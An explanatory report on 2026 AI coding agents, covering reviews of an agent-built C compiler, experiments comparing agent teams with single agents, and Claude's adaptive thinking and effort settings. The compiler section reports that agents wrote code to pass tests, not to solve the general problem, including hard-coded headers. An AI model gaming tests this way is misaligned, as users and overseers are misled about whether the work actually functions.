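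The computer scientist John Regehr (2026) tested the compiler's correctness more thoroughly. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. Earlier tests by others had found miscompilations in 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines of C and asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool and found no more miscompilations.

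Neither tool checks whether the compiler rejects invalid code, which it often fails to do. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a writer of industrial compilers, found that it accepts arithmetic on whole data structures and two declarations of the same name in the same place, both of which C forbids. The author suggests that Claude learned from published code, which rarely contains such errors. The tests in the repository may also be a cause, because they compile a program, run it and compare the output, which gives an agent no reason to make the compiler reject anything.

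### Chris Lattner's review

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner reviews the code. He created the LLVM compiler framework and Clang, the LLVM-based compiler that is GCC's main free competitor. He calls the result "a competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and considers it a milestone because the parts fit together across a large system. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture. Lattner found nothing new in the design, which closely follows LLVM.

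Lattner's main criticism is that the agents often wrote code to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He lists a toy code generator, a parser that recovers badly from errors, and hard-coded system headers. He considers the headers the most serious flaw, because a compiler that relies on them will fail when a program needs something else. Users had similar trouble within hours of the release. On new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, the compiler could not find two standard headers, so the "hello world" example from its instructions did not compile.

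Lattner concludes that the compiler won't generalize well beyond its tests. Regehr's results weaken that conclusion for the translation of valid C. He had thought the design might be too specialized to repair, but 11 small fixes were enough for the compiler to handle the programs his tools generate. Lattner's criticism still applies to headers and error handling, which those tools hardly test. Both reviewers think the compiler is far from ready for production use, and Regehr doesn't consider it even a useful prototype by professional standards.

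### What "from scratch" means here

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access and the compiler uses only Rust's standard library. Edwards objects that clean-room programmers must never have seen the original code, and Claude's training data almost certainly included GCC and Clang. Lattner says Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He doesn't think this discredits the work, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

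Shape of Code searched for a selection of the compiler's comments and found no matches elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the code is original. Waldek Hebisch (antispam@fricas.org, 2026) notes in the comp.compilers newsgroup that renaming variables and rearranging functions can make copied code look quite different. Translating the code into Rust would hide the resemblance even better.

The agents also depended on GCC while building the compiler. GCC's test suite helped define success, and GCC compiled most of the kernel while the agents searched for bugs in their own compiler. They built it "from scratch" only in the narrow sense that they started with an empty repository and wrote every line. They did not have to decide what a C compiler should do or how to tell whether it worked, which Edwards considers the hard part of most software development.

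### Earlier and later models

Carlini had set the same project for every model in the Claude 4 series. The Opus 4 models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program. Opus 4.6's compiler could build the Linux kernel, which suggests that the better model mattered a lot. However, some of the gain may have come from Carlini's own practice. Hebisch points out that Carlini's prompts presumably improved with each attempt, and Carlini does not report running Opus 4.5 with the final harness and the GCC method.

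Opus 4.6 reached its limit on this project too. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining bugs, but new features and fixes kept breaking features that already worked. Edwards took this as a sign that agents working on their own had a practical ceiling of around 100,000 lines of code.

In October 2026 a single agent produced a larger project than the compiler. Gregory Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes an operating-system kernel that one continuous coding-agent task produced in eleven days. Ginux can run some Linux programs unchanged and start Rocky Linux 10, though it is not a copy of Linux. According to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), the kernel has about 139,000 lines of code and cost about $8,000 in API fees, less than half of Carlini's bill. The project shows that a system of this size no longer needs sixteen agents, but it isn't direct evidence about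 newer Claude models because Kurtzer used Codex.

Kurtzer, a founder of the CentOS and Rocky Linux projects, was more involved than Carlini. He chose the architecture, set the conditions each stage had to meet and interpreted failures, while the agent wrote, ran and corrected the code. He also told the agent when to stop, whereas Carlini's agents ran in an endless loop. Ginux supports little hardware and has had no independent security audit, and Kurtzer calls it a research prototype.

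## When does a team of coding agents do better than a single agent?

A team of coding agents tends to do better than one agent when the job splits into nearly independent parts and the lead or the user decides in advance how those parts will fit together. When the parts are closely linked, most of the controlled experiments from 2026 favor a single agent, which has the whole job in its context window and costs less. Even on suitable work, a team's gain in quality is often small, and some of it comes from using more tokens.

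### The limit on speed

The most obvious reason to use a team is to finish sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most time that parallel work can save. Suppose one agent needs 1 unit of time for a job, and *n* agents can divide a share *p* of the work evenly. The remaining 1 − *p* has to happen in sequence, because it consists of things like planning, shared design decisions and final integration. The team's time is then (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*, and its speed-up is

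speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If four agents can divide 60% of a job, that part takes 0.6/4 = 0.15 of the original time and the rest still takes 0.4. The total is 0.55, so the team is about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent and finishes a ten-hour job in five and a half hours. Eight agents would be 2.1 times as fast. The speedup could never exceed 2.5 times, however many agents there were, because the other 40% of the job has to be done sequentially.

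The formula leaves out the time that agents spend reading the same files, exchanging messages and merging their work. If each agent added, for illustration, 3% of the original time, the speed-up would fall to 1.5 with four agents and 1.4 with eight, and sixteen agents would be barely faster than one. Beyond some size, adding agents makes the team slower, which fits Anthropic's advice to start with three to five teammates. When all sixteen agents in Carlini's compiler project hit the same Linux kernel bug, *p* was close to zero.

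Independent code review has a high *p* because three reviewers can read the same change at once, and only the combined report has to be written after they finish. If reading and checking make up 90% of the work, three reviewers are 2.5 times as fast as one. Tightly linked edits have a low *p* because an agent can't finish the code that calls a function until another agent has decided what inputs the function accepts. If only 20% of such a job can run in parallel, four agents are less than 1.2 times as fast as one.

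The main advantage of a review team is probably speed rather than finding more problems. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on writing review comments and revising code. The single agents did about as well and sometimes better, even though recent multi-agent systems use a specialist for each aspect of quality, like the separate security and performance reviewers in Anthropic's example.

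### Four ways to divide a repository

Dividing a codebase among agents involves a trade-off, which Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express as a formula. For a division *P* of the files among agents, the total cost is

T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

W is the time taken by the longest chain of sequential work. C is the sum of the dependencies between different agents' files, and α is the weight on C. Assigning one agent to each file keeps W low but makes C high. With a single agent, C is zero, but W is the time needed for the whole job because one agent does all the work in sequence.

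Their system, Co-Coder, looks for a division between these extremes. A model first writes a blueprint that lists each file's functions and imports. Co-Coder links two files strongly if one uses many of the other's definitions. It handles widely imported files separately, puts files that import many others into one integration group, and clusters the rest so that strongly linked files go to the same agent. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready.

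The researchers tested four arrangements on 28 Python projects, with three runs each. The ten small projects in DevEval average 243 lines in the original version, and the 18 larger ones in CodeProjectEval average 2,371. Every arrangement started from the same specifications and blueprint, and the score was the share of unit tests that the finished project passed.

| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed | Time | Cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | Time | Cost |
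| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Assigning a separate agent to each file cost 44% to 60% more than using a single agent, and the resulting code passed only slightly more tests. The agents often wrote files that didn't fit together and then had to redo them. Co-Coder beat the single agent on quality, time and cost.

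Agent teams were the fastest and cheapest arrangement on the larger projects but had the lowest score. On the database project tinydb, the team passed an average of 67.3 out of 204 tests, compared with 126 for Co-Coder. With a standard deviation of 95.2, the team's average works out to about 202 tests passed in one run and none in the other two. Four other projects also had one successful run and two complete failures. Much of the teams' low score therefore comes from runs that produced nothing usable, rather than from uniformly worse code.

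All four arrangements, including agent teams, ran on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For agent teams, the researchers connected the model to Claude Code through a proxy. Anthropic develops Claude Code for its own models, so a mismatch between model and harness may have caused some of the complete failures. The other three arrangements used a different harness, OpenHands, and the experiment had no single Claude Code session for comparison. The experiment provides very little evidence of how well a team of Opus 4.6 agents works.

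The experiment is better evidence about how to divide work, because the other three arrangements shared both a model and a harness. Co-Coder's advantage over the single agent was generally larger on projects with more links between files (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). Grouping files may not explain the whole advantage, because Co-Coder also has repair rounds, in which a leader runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the relevant file. If almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and works like a single agent.

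### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Agents that work in separate copies of a repository have to merge their changes. If two agents have edited the same lines differently, git reports a merge conflict and someone has to resolve it. A semantic conflict, where one change breaks something the other relies on, is harder to notice because git merges the changes without an error.

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe a program that reads prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores prices temporarily so that the program doesn't have to query the database every time, and changes the existing function `update_price` to delete the old price from the cache. Agent B, working from the original code, adds `bulk_update`, which writes many new prices directly to the database.

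A's tests pass because, in A's copy, every price update clears the cache. B's tests pass because B's copy has no cache. The edits don't overlap, so git merges them. The merged program then does this:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run `bulk_update` with a new price of 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100, but should be 80 |

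Each agent's code was correct for the repository it started with. The fix is a line in `bulk_update` that clears the cache, but B had no way to know there would be a cache. A test that reads a price, runs a bulk update and reads the price again would reveal the fault, but neither agent had a reason to write one.

Xia and colleagues measured such failures by running the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code, then counting the tests that failed only after the merge. In one experiment, a script changed a helper function in the web framework Django, for example by renaming it, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When GPT-5.5 first received a short, accurate description of the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

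The researchers found almost no such failures in real project history. Agents redid the work of 417 pairs of Django pull requests in 834 runs, and only one run had a test that failed because of the merge. An earlier version of the grading had suggested many more, partly because it tested each change only on its own task's tests but the merged code on both sets. But these pull requests had already passed human review, so people had probably already made them compatible, and the researchers had excluded pairs with textual conflicts. The 97% failure rate, by contrast, comes from tasks designed to cause failures. How often semantic conflicts occur in a working agent team is still unknown.

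### Can agents talk their way out of a conflict?

Messages between teammates ought to help B find out about A's cache. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much communication helps. Two agents got separate requests for the same repository, and a run succeeded only if the combined code met both. The tests with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code used 50 pairs of contradictory requests, which call for incompatible edits to the same code even though a solution that satisfies both exists, and 35 pairs of complementary requests, which require the two agents' code to share an interface.

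In this table, cost is relative to one agent that has both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates to two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
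| In parallel, aware but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, inboxes and planned checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| In parallel, messages plus the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

One contradictory pair concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first request is to reject non-ASCII letters and reserved words such as `True`, and the second is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar`. Working in parallel, one agent rewrote the body of the function and the other added its option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no automatic merge passed both sets. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, it added the option to the new rules and the result passed both sets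 of tests.

On contradictory requests, telling each agent about the other or letting them exchange messages through a shared file did not improve success by a statistically significant amount. Giving them inboxes with planned checkpoints did, but they still succeeded only 32% of the time and cost more than twice as much as a single agent.

In 88% of conversations about contradictory requests, the agents discussed the code they both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit, because they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. Claude Code's automatic message delivery may help, but a message can still arrive after the edit it was supposed to prevent.

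Success on contradictory requests rose to 56% when each agent also received the other's request. The agents then assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of conversations. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the pair effectively became a single agent.

Access to the correct tests helped a single agent much more than it helped a pair. On contradictory requests, the single agent's success rate rose from 62% to 98%, while that of two parallel agents unaware of each other rose from 16% to 38%. The tests let an agent correct mistakes in its own task, such as a wrong return value or code in the wrong place. But each parallel agent had only the tests for its own request, so it couldn't use them to find out that the other agent was rewriting the same function.

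Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their success rates don't predict how often ordinary teams fail. Their parallel agents had no lead and worked for different people. Their setup in which one agent delegates to two subagents is closer to an agent team, because the delegating agent knows both requests. It did far better than the unaware pair on contradictory requests, but no better than a single agent working alone, and it cost 58% more.

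### Warning agents or scheduling their work

Another approach is to plan the work so that conflicts don't arise. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) presents NP-Bench, a benchmark that compares three arrangements: agents work without coordination, software warns an agent when a teammate changes a file relevant to its work, or a planner gives each agent its instructions before work starts.

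The planner needs information about which files each task will change and which interfaces it uses. It assigns agents that run at the same time to different files, and it merges a change to an interface before the code that depends on it. In nine simulated scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the planner. Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, but they came too late when agents edited at the same time.

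Muku also tested real agents. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. The files merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. With Opus 4.8, all 15 runs without coordination failed, as did all 15 with a warning, but all 15 with a plan succeeded. With a plan, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

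The comparison favors the planner, because the plan described the new field exactly, while agents learned from the warning only that a teammate might be editing something. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of early information from that of precise information. Both probably matter, since an accurate description rescued most runs in the Django experiment, and agents in the contradictory tasks often read useful messages only after they had started editing. Muku was also testing his own software and specified the files and interfaces by hand. In an agent team, the lead would have to work these out from the user's request.

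The price example shows why a list of files may not be enough. If `bulk_update` is in its own file, the two tasks change different files, so a planner that compares only files will let them run in parallel. Anthropic's advice to give each teammate different files wouldn't prevent this bug either. The lead has to notice that both tasks affect how the program stores prices and make the bulk update depend on the cache task, so that the teammate doing the update can read the finished cache code. This is safer, but the team loses some of the speed-up because the two tasks no longer run in parallel.

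### Better teamwork or more tokens?

A team can also score higher simply because it does more work. To control for this, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared scores at equal time and equal cost. The paper studied subagents, not agent teams. Most of its tests had OpenAI's Codex build complete programs, using 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run to check its own version.

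With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average score on NL2Repo from 67.7% to 70.6% of hidden tests passed, while the average cost rose from $3.02 to $11.56. On ProgramBench, the score rose from 76.2% to 77.4% and the cost from $5.69 to $18.32. These gains are small, given that two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

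Subagents helped more on difficult ProgramBench tasks, often because the single agent stopped too early. On a task to rebuild a database tool called atlas, a single agent passed 47% of the tests and a group with subagents passed 77%. A single agent passed 75% when it was also told to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code. Over 16 hard tasks, this instruction raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%.

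The advantage shrank as models improved. On the same 16 tasks, subagents added 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked longer before stopping on its own. The extra instruction no longer helped GPT-6.1 Sol.

Subagents had another advantage in long runs. After many hours of work, a single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code. Lyu and colleagues found that new sessions with empty context windows made faster early progress on that code, and a user can start a new session without a team. Subagents also divided the program into more files and shorter functions. When rebuilding the file-comparison tool delta, the single agent wrote nearly everything in one file, and fresh sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol did not close the gap.

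A smaller test used Claude Code with Opus 5.5. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, mainly because of one task. Each result comes from a single run per task, so neither difference is very reliable.

Other experiments also show that teams can gain from extra work, but the results differ on which tasks benefit. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also reports that teams scored higher on ProgramBench, at higher cost and with more time, but they gained most on easy tasks. Those teams used a purpose-built system instead of a product's own subagents, which may explain the difference. *TeamBench* (2026), which enforces separate roles, found that teams rarely beat single agents on average across 13 models.

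Comparing at equal time favors teams more, since several agents can use more tokens in the same period. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 two hours on each of two hard ProgramBench tasks. From the one-hour mark, four agents were ahead of two, and two were ahead of a single Claude Code session. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) found a smaller difference with matched computing time. Its team passed 48.25% of tests and a single agent passed 45.80%, and neither completed a whole project.

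### Opus 4.6 with an equal budget

One study, *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), compares several Opus 4.6 agents with a single Opus 4.6 session at the same token cost. It uses the researchers' own framework, built on top of Claude Code, rather than Anthropic's agent teams feature. A supervisor watches the agents, decides why they are stuck, and changes their number, roles and instructions. The four tasks were to write fast GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor.

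The team's advantage was clearest on a kernel that DeepSeek's V3 model uses to generate text. The single session reached 0.51 times the speed of an expert-written version, while the team reached 0.74 times using the same number of tokens. On a task combining matrix multiplication with communication between processors, the single session was 1.08 times as fast as the reference code and the team was 1.18 times as fast. The team was also ahead on the other two tasks. Each result is the better of two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

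On the first task, the single agent gave up on a difficult but faster type of processor instruction after repeated failures, then spent its budget improving a slower design. The supervisor kept the team working on the difficult approach. At one point it told one agent to work only on the failing part and another to improve the rest, so that the first agent's failure would not delay the second.

A fixed team did much worse. It ran on Opus 4.7 and had four roles (profiler, hardware researcher, planner and implementer). Its agents coordinated through messages and shared files, which makes it more like an ordinary agent team than the supervised one. The researcher had information on the memory layout the processor required, but the implementer had written a different one. They exchanged messages about the bug and agreed on the numbers, but no agent opened the source file to check the layout.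 A single agent with both pieces of information in its context window would probably have found the mistake sooner. Cao and colleagues give the fixed team's speed as 31% of the expert version's in their experiments but 55% in their introduction, so it is unclear whether the team did worse or slightly better than the single Opus 4.6 session.

Later tests with Opus 5.5 gave mixed results at equal cost. After $300 of work on a kernel for an AMD processor, the team's version was 2.13 times as fast as the existing one, and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. After $200 of work on speeding up a model running on a Mac, the two were almost equal, with improvements of 5.6% and 4.7%.

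None of these experiments compares Anthropic's agent teams with a single session on Opus 4.6 at an equal token budget. Agent teams are awkward to benchmark because researchers usually run tests from scripts, which can't start teammates. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tests Claude Code with and without parallel agents under the same time limit, but it uses a different feature, Dynamic Workflow.

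When an Opus 4.6 team produces better code than a single session, it is therefore unclear whether the messages and shared task list helped or the team just used more tokens. A fair test would give a single session, a session with subagents and an agent team the same tasks, effort level and token budget, and repeat each run several times. It would also need to include ordinary changes to existing software, because GPU kernels have an unusually clear measure of success and most of the other experiments build programs from scratch.

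## How does adaptive thinking decide how much to reason?

With adaptive thinking, Claude assesses each request and either answers directly or reasons first, for as long as it judges useful. Developers no longer set a number of thinking tokens. They can set an effort level, which makes Claude more or less likely to think, and they can ask for more or less thinking in the prompt. Anthropic has not published how it trained the model to make this judgment.

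### The old thinking budget

According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the thinking budget (`budget_tokens` in the request) must be at least 1,024 tokens and normally less than the limit on total output. Claude treats the budget as a target and may stop thinking well before reaching it. Anthropic suggests starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones.

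A fixed budget suits a program that sends the same kind of request all day, and Anthropic still recommends one where a developer needs predictable delays or precise control of thinking costs. Requests in a coding session vary more. A budget of 1,024 tokens is plenty for renaming a variable but probably far too small for finding a bug that appears only under heavy load. A budget of 16,000 tokens is large enough for finding the bug, but Claude then also thinks before renaming the variable, because a fixed budget makes it think every time the user asks for something.

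The harness could change the budget between the two jobs, but it would lose the prompt cache. In a test on Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic raised the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens mid-conversation, and the API had to process and store all 1,370 cached tokens again. In a long coding session, the same change could require reprocessing hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A fixed budget also means that Opus 4.6 can think only before its first tool call, so it would have to do all its reasoning about the bug before reading any code. Opus 4.5 could think between tool calls with a fixed budget, but only if the developer turned on a beta feature.

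### Thinking between tool calls

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that under adaptive thinking, Claude may answer a simple factual question without thinking, while a tricky debugging task triggers deeper reasoning. Claude decides separately for each request. Since the harness sends a new request after every tool result, Claude can think again whenever it learns something, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking.

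Suppose a login test fails once the server has been running for an hour. A session might go like this:

1. Claude thinks about possible causes, such as an expired login token or a dropped database connection, and asks to read the test.
2. The test contains nothing surprising. Without thinking, Claude asks to read `auth.py`, the file that handles logins.
3. The code retries a failed login but never renews the expired token. Claude thinks about where the renewal belongs and edits the file.
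4. Claude runs the tests without thinking.
5. The tests pass, and Claude reports the fix.

With a fixed budget on Opus 4.6, all the thinking would have come in step 1, before Claude saw the faulty code.

The first request after a new instruction usually gets most of the reasoning, and Anthropic says that requests that only process a tool result can skip thinking at any effort level. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. This saves tokens on routine steps, but it could leave too little reasoning for the hardest problem if that comes up hours into a session. Some Claude Code users complained during 2026 that the model thought too little.

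### What is known about the decision

Hallie (2026), who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that thinking, tool calls and text to the user are all ordinary output tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. The effort level is part of the model's input, alongside the user's prompt, and the model learned in training how to behave at each level. Token prediction therefore probably also determines whether the model reasons first or goes straight to an answer or a tool call.

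Effort also affects how certain Claude must be before it treats a task as finished. In Hallie's example, Claude plans to test three explanations for a bug, finds the cause with the first test, and drops the other two. At a higher effort level, it is more likely to check them anyway.

Anthropic has said little about the training. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says that in adaptive mode the model can "calibrate its own depth of reasoning", but it names only general training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Hallie adds that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. Neither source explains how Anthropic rewarded a good decision to think or penalized a wasteful one, so outsiders can't tell how the model recognizes hard problems or which kinds it is likely to mistake for easy ones.

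### Four effort levels

The effort setting is older than adaptive thinking. On Opus 4.5, developers used it together with a thinking budget. Opus 4.6 added the max level, which the developer toolkit LangChain listed at the time as exclusive to that model. Adaptive thinking lets Claude choose whether to think, while effort shifts that choice and also affects the rest of the response. The two settings are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, which gained adaptive thinking on 17 February, describes them as if they were the same.

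In July 2026, Anthropic described the effect of the four original levels on thinking as follows. The suggested uses come from Anthropic's *Effort*.

| Level | Thinking | Suggested use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks | Simple or urgent tasks, such as jobs for subagents |
| Medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple queries | Agent work that has to balance quality, speed and cost |
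| High (default) | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex reasoning and difficult coding |
| Max | Always, with no limit on depth | Problems that need the most thorough analysis |

By December, Anthropic had made these descriptions more cautious. At high effort, Claude "thinks on most requests that benefit from it", and no level guarantees thinking on every request. This wording is closer to the February system card, which said Opus 4.6 would think on most queries at high effort.

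Effort works even with thinking switched off because it applies to every token Claude writes. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, start work without explaining its plan, and confirm the result briefly. At higher levels, it makes more tool calls, may explain the plan first, and writes fuller summaries and code comments. For instance, if Claude is asked to change a setting at low effort, it might edit one file and reply that it has finished. At high effort, it might also search for other code that uses the setting, run the tests, and list what it changed.

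For a coding agent, the effect on tool calls may matter as much as the effect on thinking. Each extra call adds a result to the context window and leads to another request, but it may also reveal a mistake. Hallie says that at low effort Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to spend tokens looking for it. This is more convenient when the user is there to answer than when the agent has been left to work overnight.

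Effort has less effect on the length of visible answers in newer models. Anthropic says lower effort doesn't reliably shorten them on Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Fable 5.2. Developers who want shorter answers from these models have to ask for them in the prompt.

### A request and its token limit

A minimal request to Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-6",
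  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "thinking": { "type": "adaptive" },
  "output_config": { "effort": "medium" },
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": "Why does the login test fail after an hour?" }
  ]
}
```

`messages` holds the conversation, which here is a single question. The `thinking` line turns on adaptive thinking, and Opus 4.6 doesn't think without it. The `output_config` line sets the effort level, which is high by default.

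The remaining line, `max_tokens`, sets a hard limit on how many tokens Claude can write for this request, including its thinking. Effort is only guidance, so a hard question can still get a long response at low effort, up to that limit.

A limit that is generous for an answer can be too low for thinking and an answer together. Suppose Claude uses 3,400 tokens to think about the login test and needs another 1,100 to explain the cause and write the fix. With a limit of 4,096, only 696 tokens remain for the answer, which breaks off a little under two thirds of the way through. The response ends with `stop_reason: "max_tokens"`. At $25 per million output tokens, the developer has paid about 10 cents for an incomplete fix. If Claude had used all 4,096 tokens for thinking, there would have been no answer.

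The developer can then raise the limit or lower the effort. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the same response would fit and cost about 11 cents, since Anthropic charges only for tokens that Claude produces. At lower effort, Claude might think for 1,500 tokens and finish within the original limit for less than 7 cents. Anthropic advises raising the limit if the question needed the reasoning, and lowering the effort if Claude overthought it. For newer models at the highest effort levels, it suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

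`max_tokens` can't limit the cost of a whole coding task because it applies to each request separately. Forty requests with a limit of 16,000 tokens each could produce 640,000 tokens of output, which would cost $16. Some models also accept a task budget, an advisory limit on the whole cycle of tool calls. Hallie says that models are trained to wrap up their work as they approach this limit.

### Steering by prompt and command

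Developers can also influence thinking in plain language. An instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) affects every request. Anthropic's sample wording tells Claude that thinking adds delay and to answer directly when in doubt. A phrase in a single message affects only that turn, such as "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. A harness could add the first phrase to requests for a plan and the second to requests for a routine confirmation.

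Small changes in wording can alter the result, so Anthropic recommends trying a different effort level first and measuring the effect of any phrase on real requests. The phrase that discourages thinking is less useful on some newer models. In Anthropic's tests, it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

In Claude Code, users can change the effort level with the `/effort` command, for example `/effort medium`. The guide *Switch /model, /effort, and /fast mid-conversation* says the change takes effect immediately in the current conversation, so users keep their context. Adding the keyword "ultrathink" to a message asks for more thinking. MCP Directory's *Claude Code Effort Levels Explained (2026)* (2026) says the keyword applies to a single turn and warns against confusing it with "ultracode", which changes Claude's behavior for the whole session.

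Hallie recommends leaving effort at the default for most tasks and checking the prompt first when Claude gets something wrong. If the prompt was clear, more effort may help when Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, but a more capable model is the better choice when Claude read everything, clearly tried and still failed. Lower effort shortens the wait because Claude writes fewer tokens, while fast mode makes it write them faster.

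### Paying for thinking the user can't see

Anthropic charges for every token of thinking, but the API returns at most a summary, which a different model writes at no extra charge, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Opus 4.6 returns this summary by default. Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty thinking block unless the developer asks for the summary, so a person supervising an agent may see none of its reasoning. Leaving out the summary lets the answer appear sooner but doesn't reduce the charge.

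Developers can see how much they paid for thinking in the usage figures of each response. In Anthropic's example, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking. The visible part of the response was about 36 tokens, or roughly a tenth of the bill for output.

Each thinking block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The program that called Claude can't read this copy, but during tool use it must send the block back unchanged so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Some newer models can't read each other's blocks, so a session that switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, for example, keeps the visible conversation but loses the earlier reasoning.

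### Why changing effort can be expensive

The prompt cache works only if the beginning of a new request exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one. The API writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level changes the text that the cache has to match. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* says that on most models, each effort level has its own cache, and the first request after a change reprocesses the whole conversation.

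Anthropic demonstrates this with three requests to Opus 5.5 about a passage from a novel:

| Request | Effort | Tokens stored in cache | Tokens read from cache |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First | Medium | 3,546 | 0 |
| Second | Medium | 0 | 3,546 |
| Third | Low | 3,546 | 0 |

Losing the cache costs much more in a long coding session. With a history of 100,000 tokens on Opus 4.6, the next request costs 5 cents for cached input, or 50 cents for uncached input plus a charge for storing the cache again. To recover the extra 45 cents, the lower effort level would have to save 18,000 output tokens. It might do so if hours of routine work remain, but not if the user lowers the effort for one easy question and then raises it again. Claude Code asks the user to confirm a change that would discard a usable cache.

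Anthropic therefore recommends choosing the effort level at the start of a session, while *Switch /model, /effort, and /fast mid-conversation* recommends adjusting it as the work changes. Either can be right, depending on how long the conversation is and how much work is left. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* suggests switching when something else, such as compaction, is about to break the cache anyway.

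Several newer models, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, largely avoid this problem with per-message effort, a beta feature that sets a new effort level in a message added to the end of the conversation. The earlier text stays the same, so the cache still works. Opus 4.6 doesn't have this option. A phrase such as "Please think hard before responding" also preserves the cache, because it is part of the newest message.

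### What more thinking buys

Artificial Analysis tested Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking at max effort and with no thinking at high effort. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* reproduce the firm's scores.

| Test | Adaptive thinking, max effort | No thinking, high effort |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Intelligence Index (average of ten tests) | 53 | 46.5 |
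| Coding Index | 48.1 | 47.6 |
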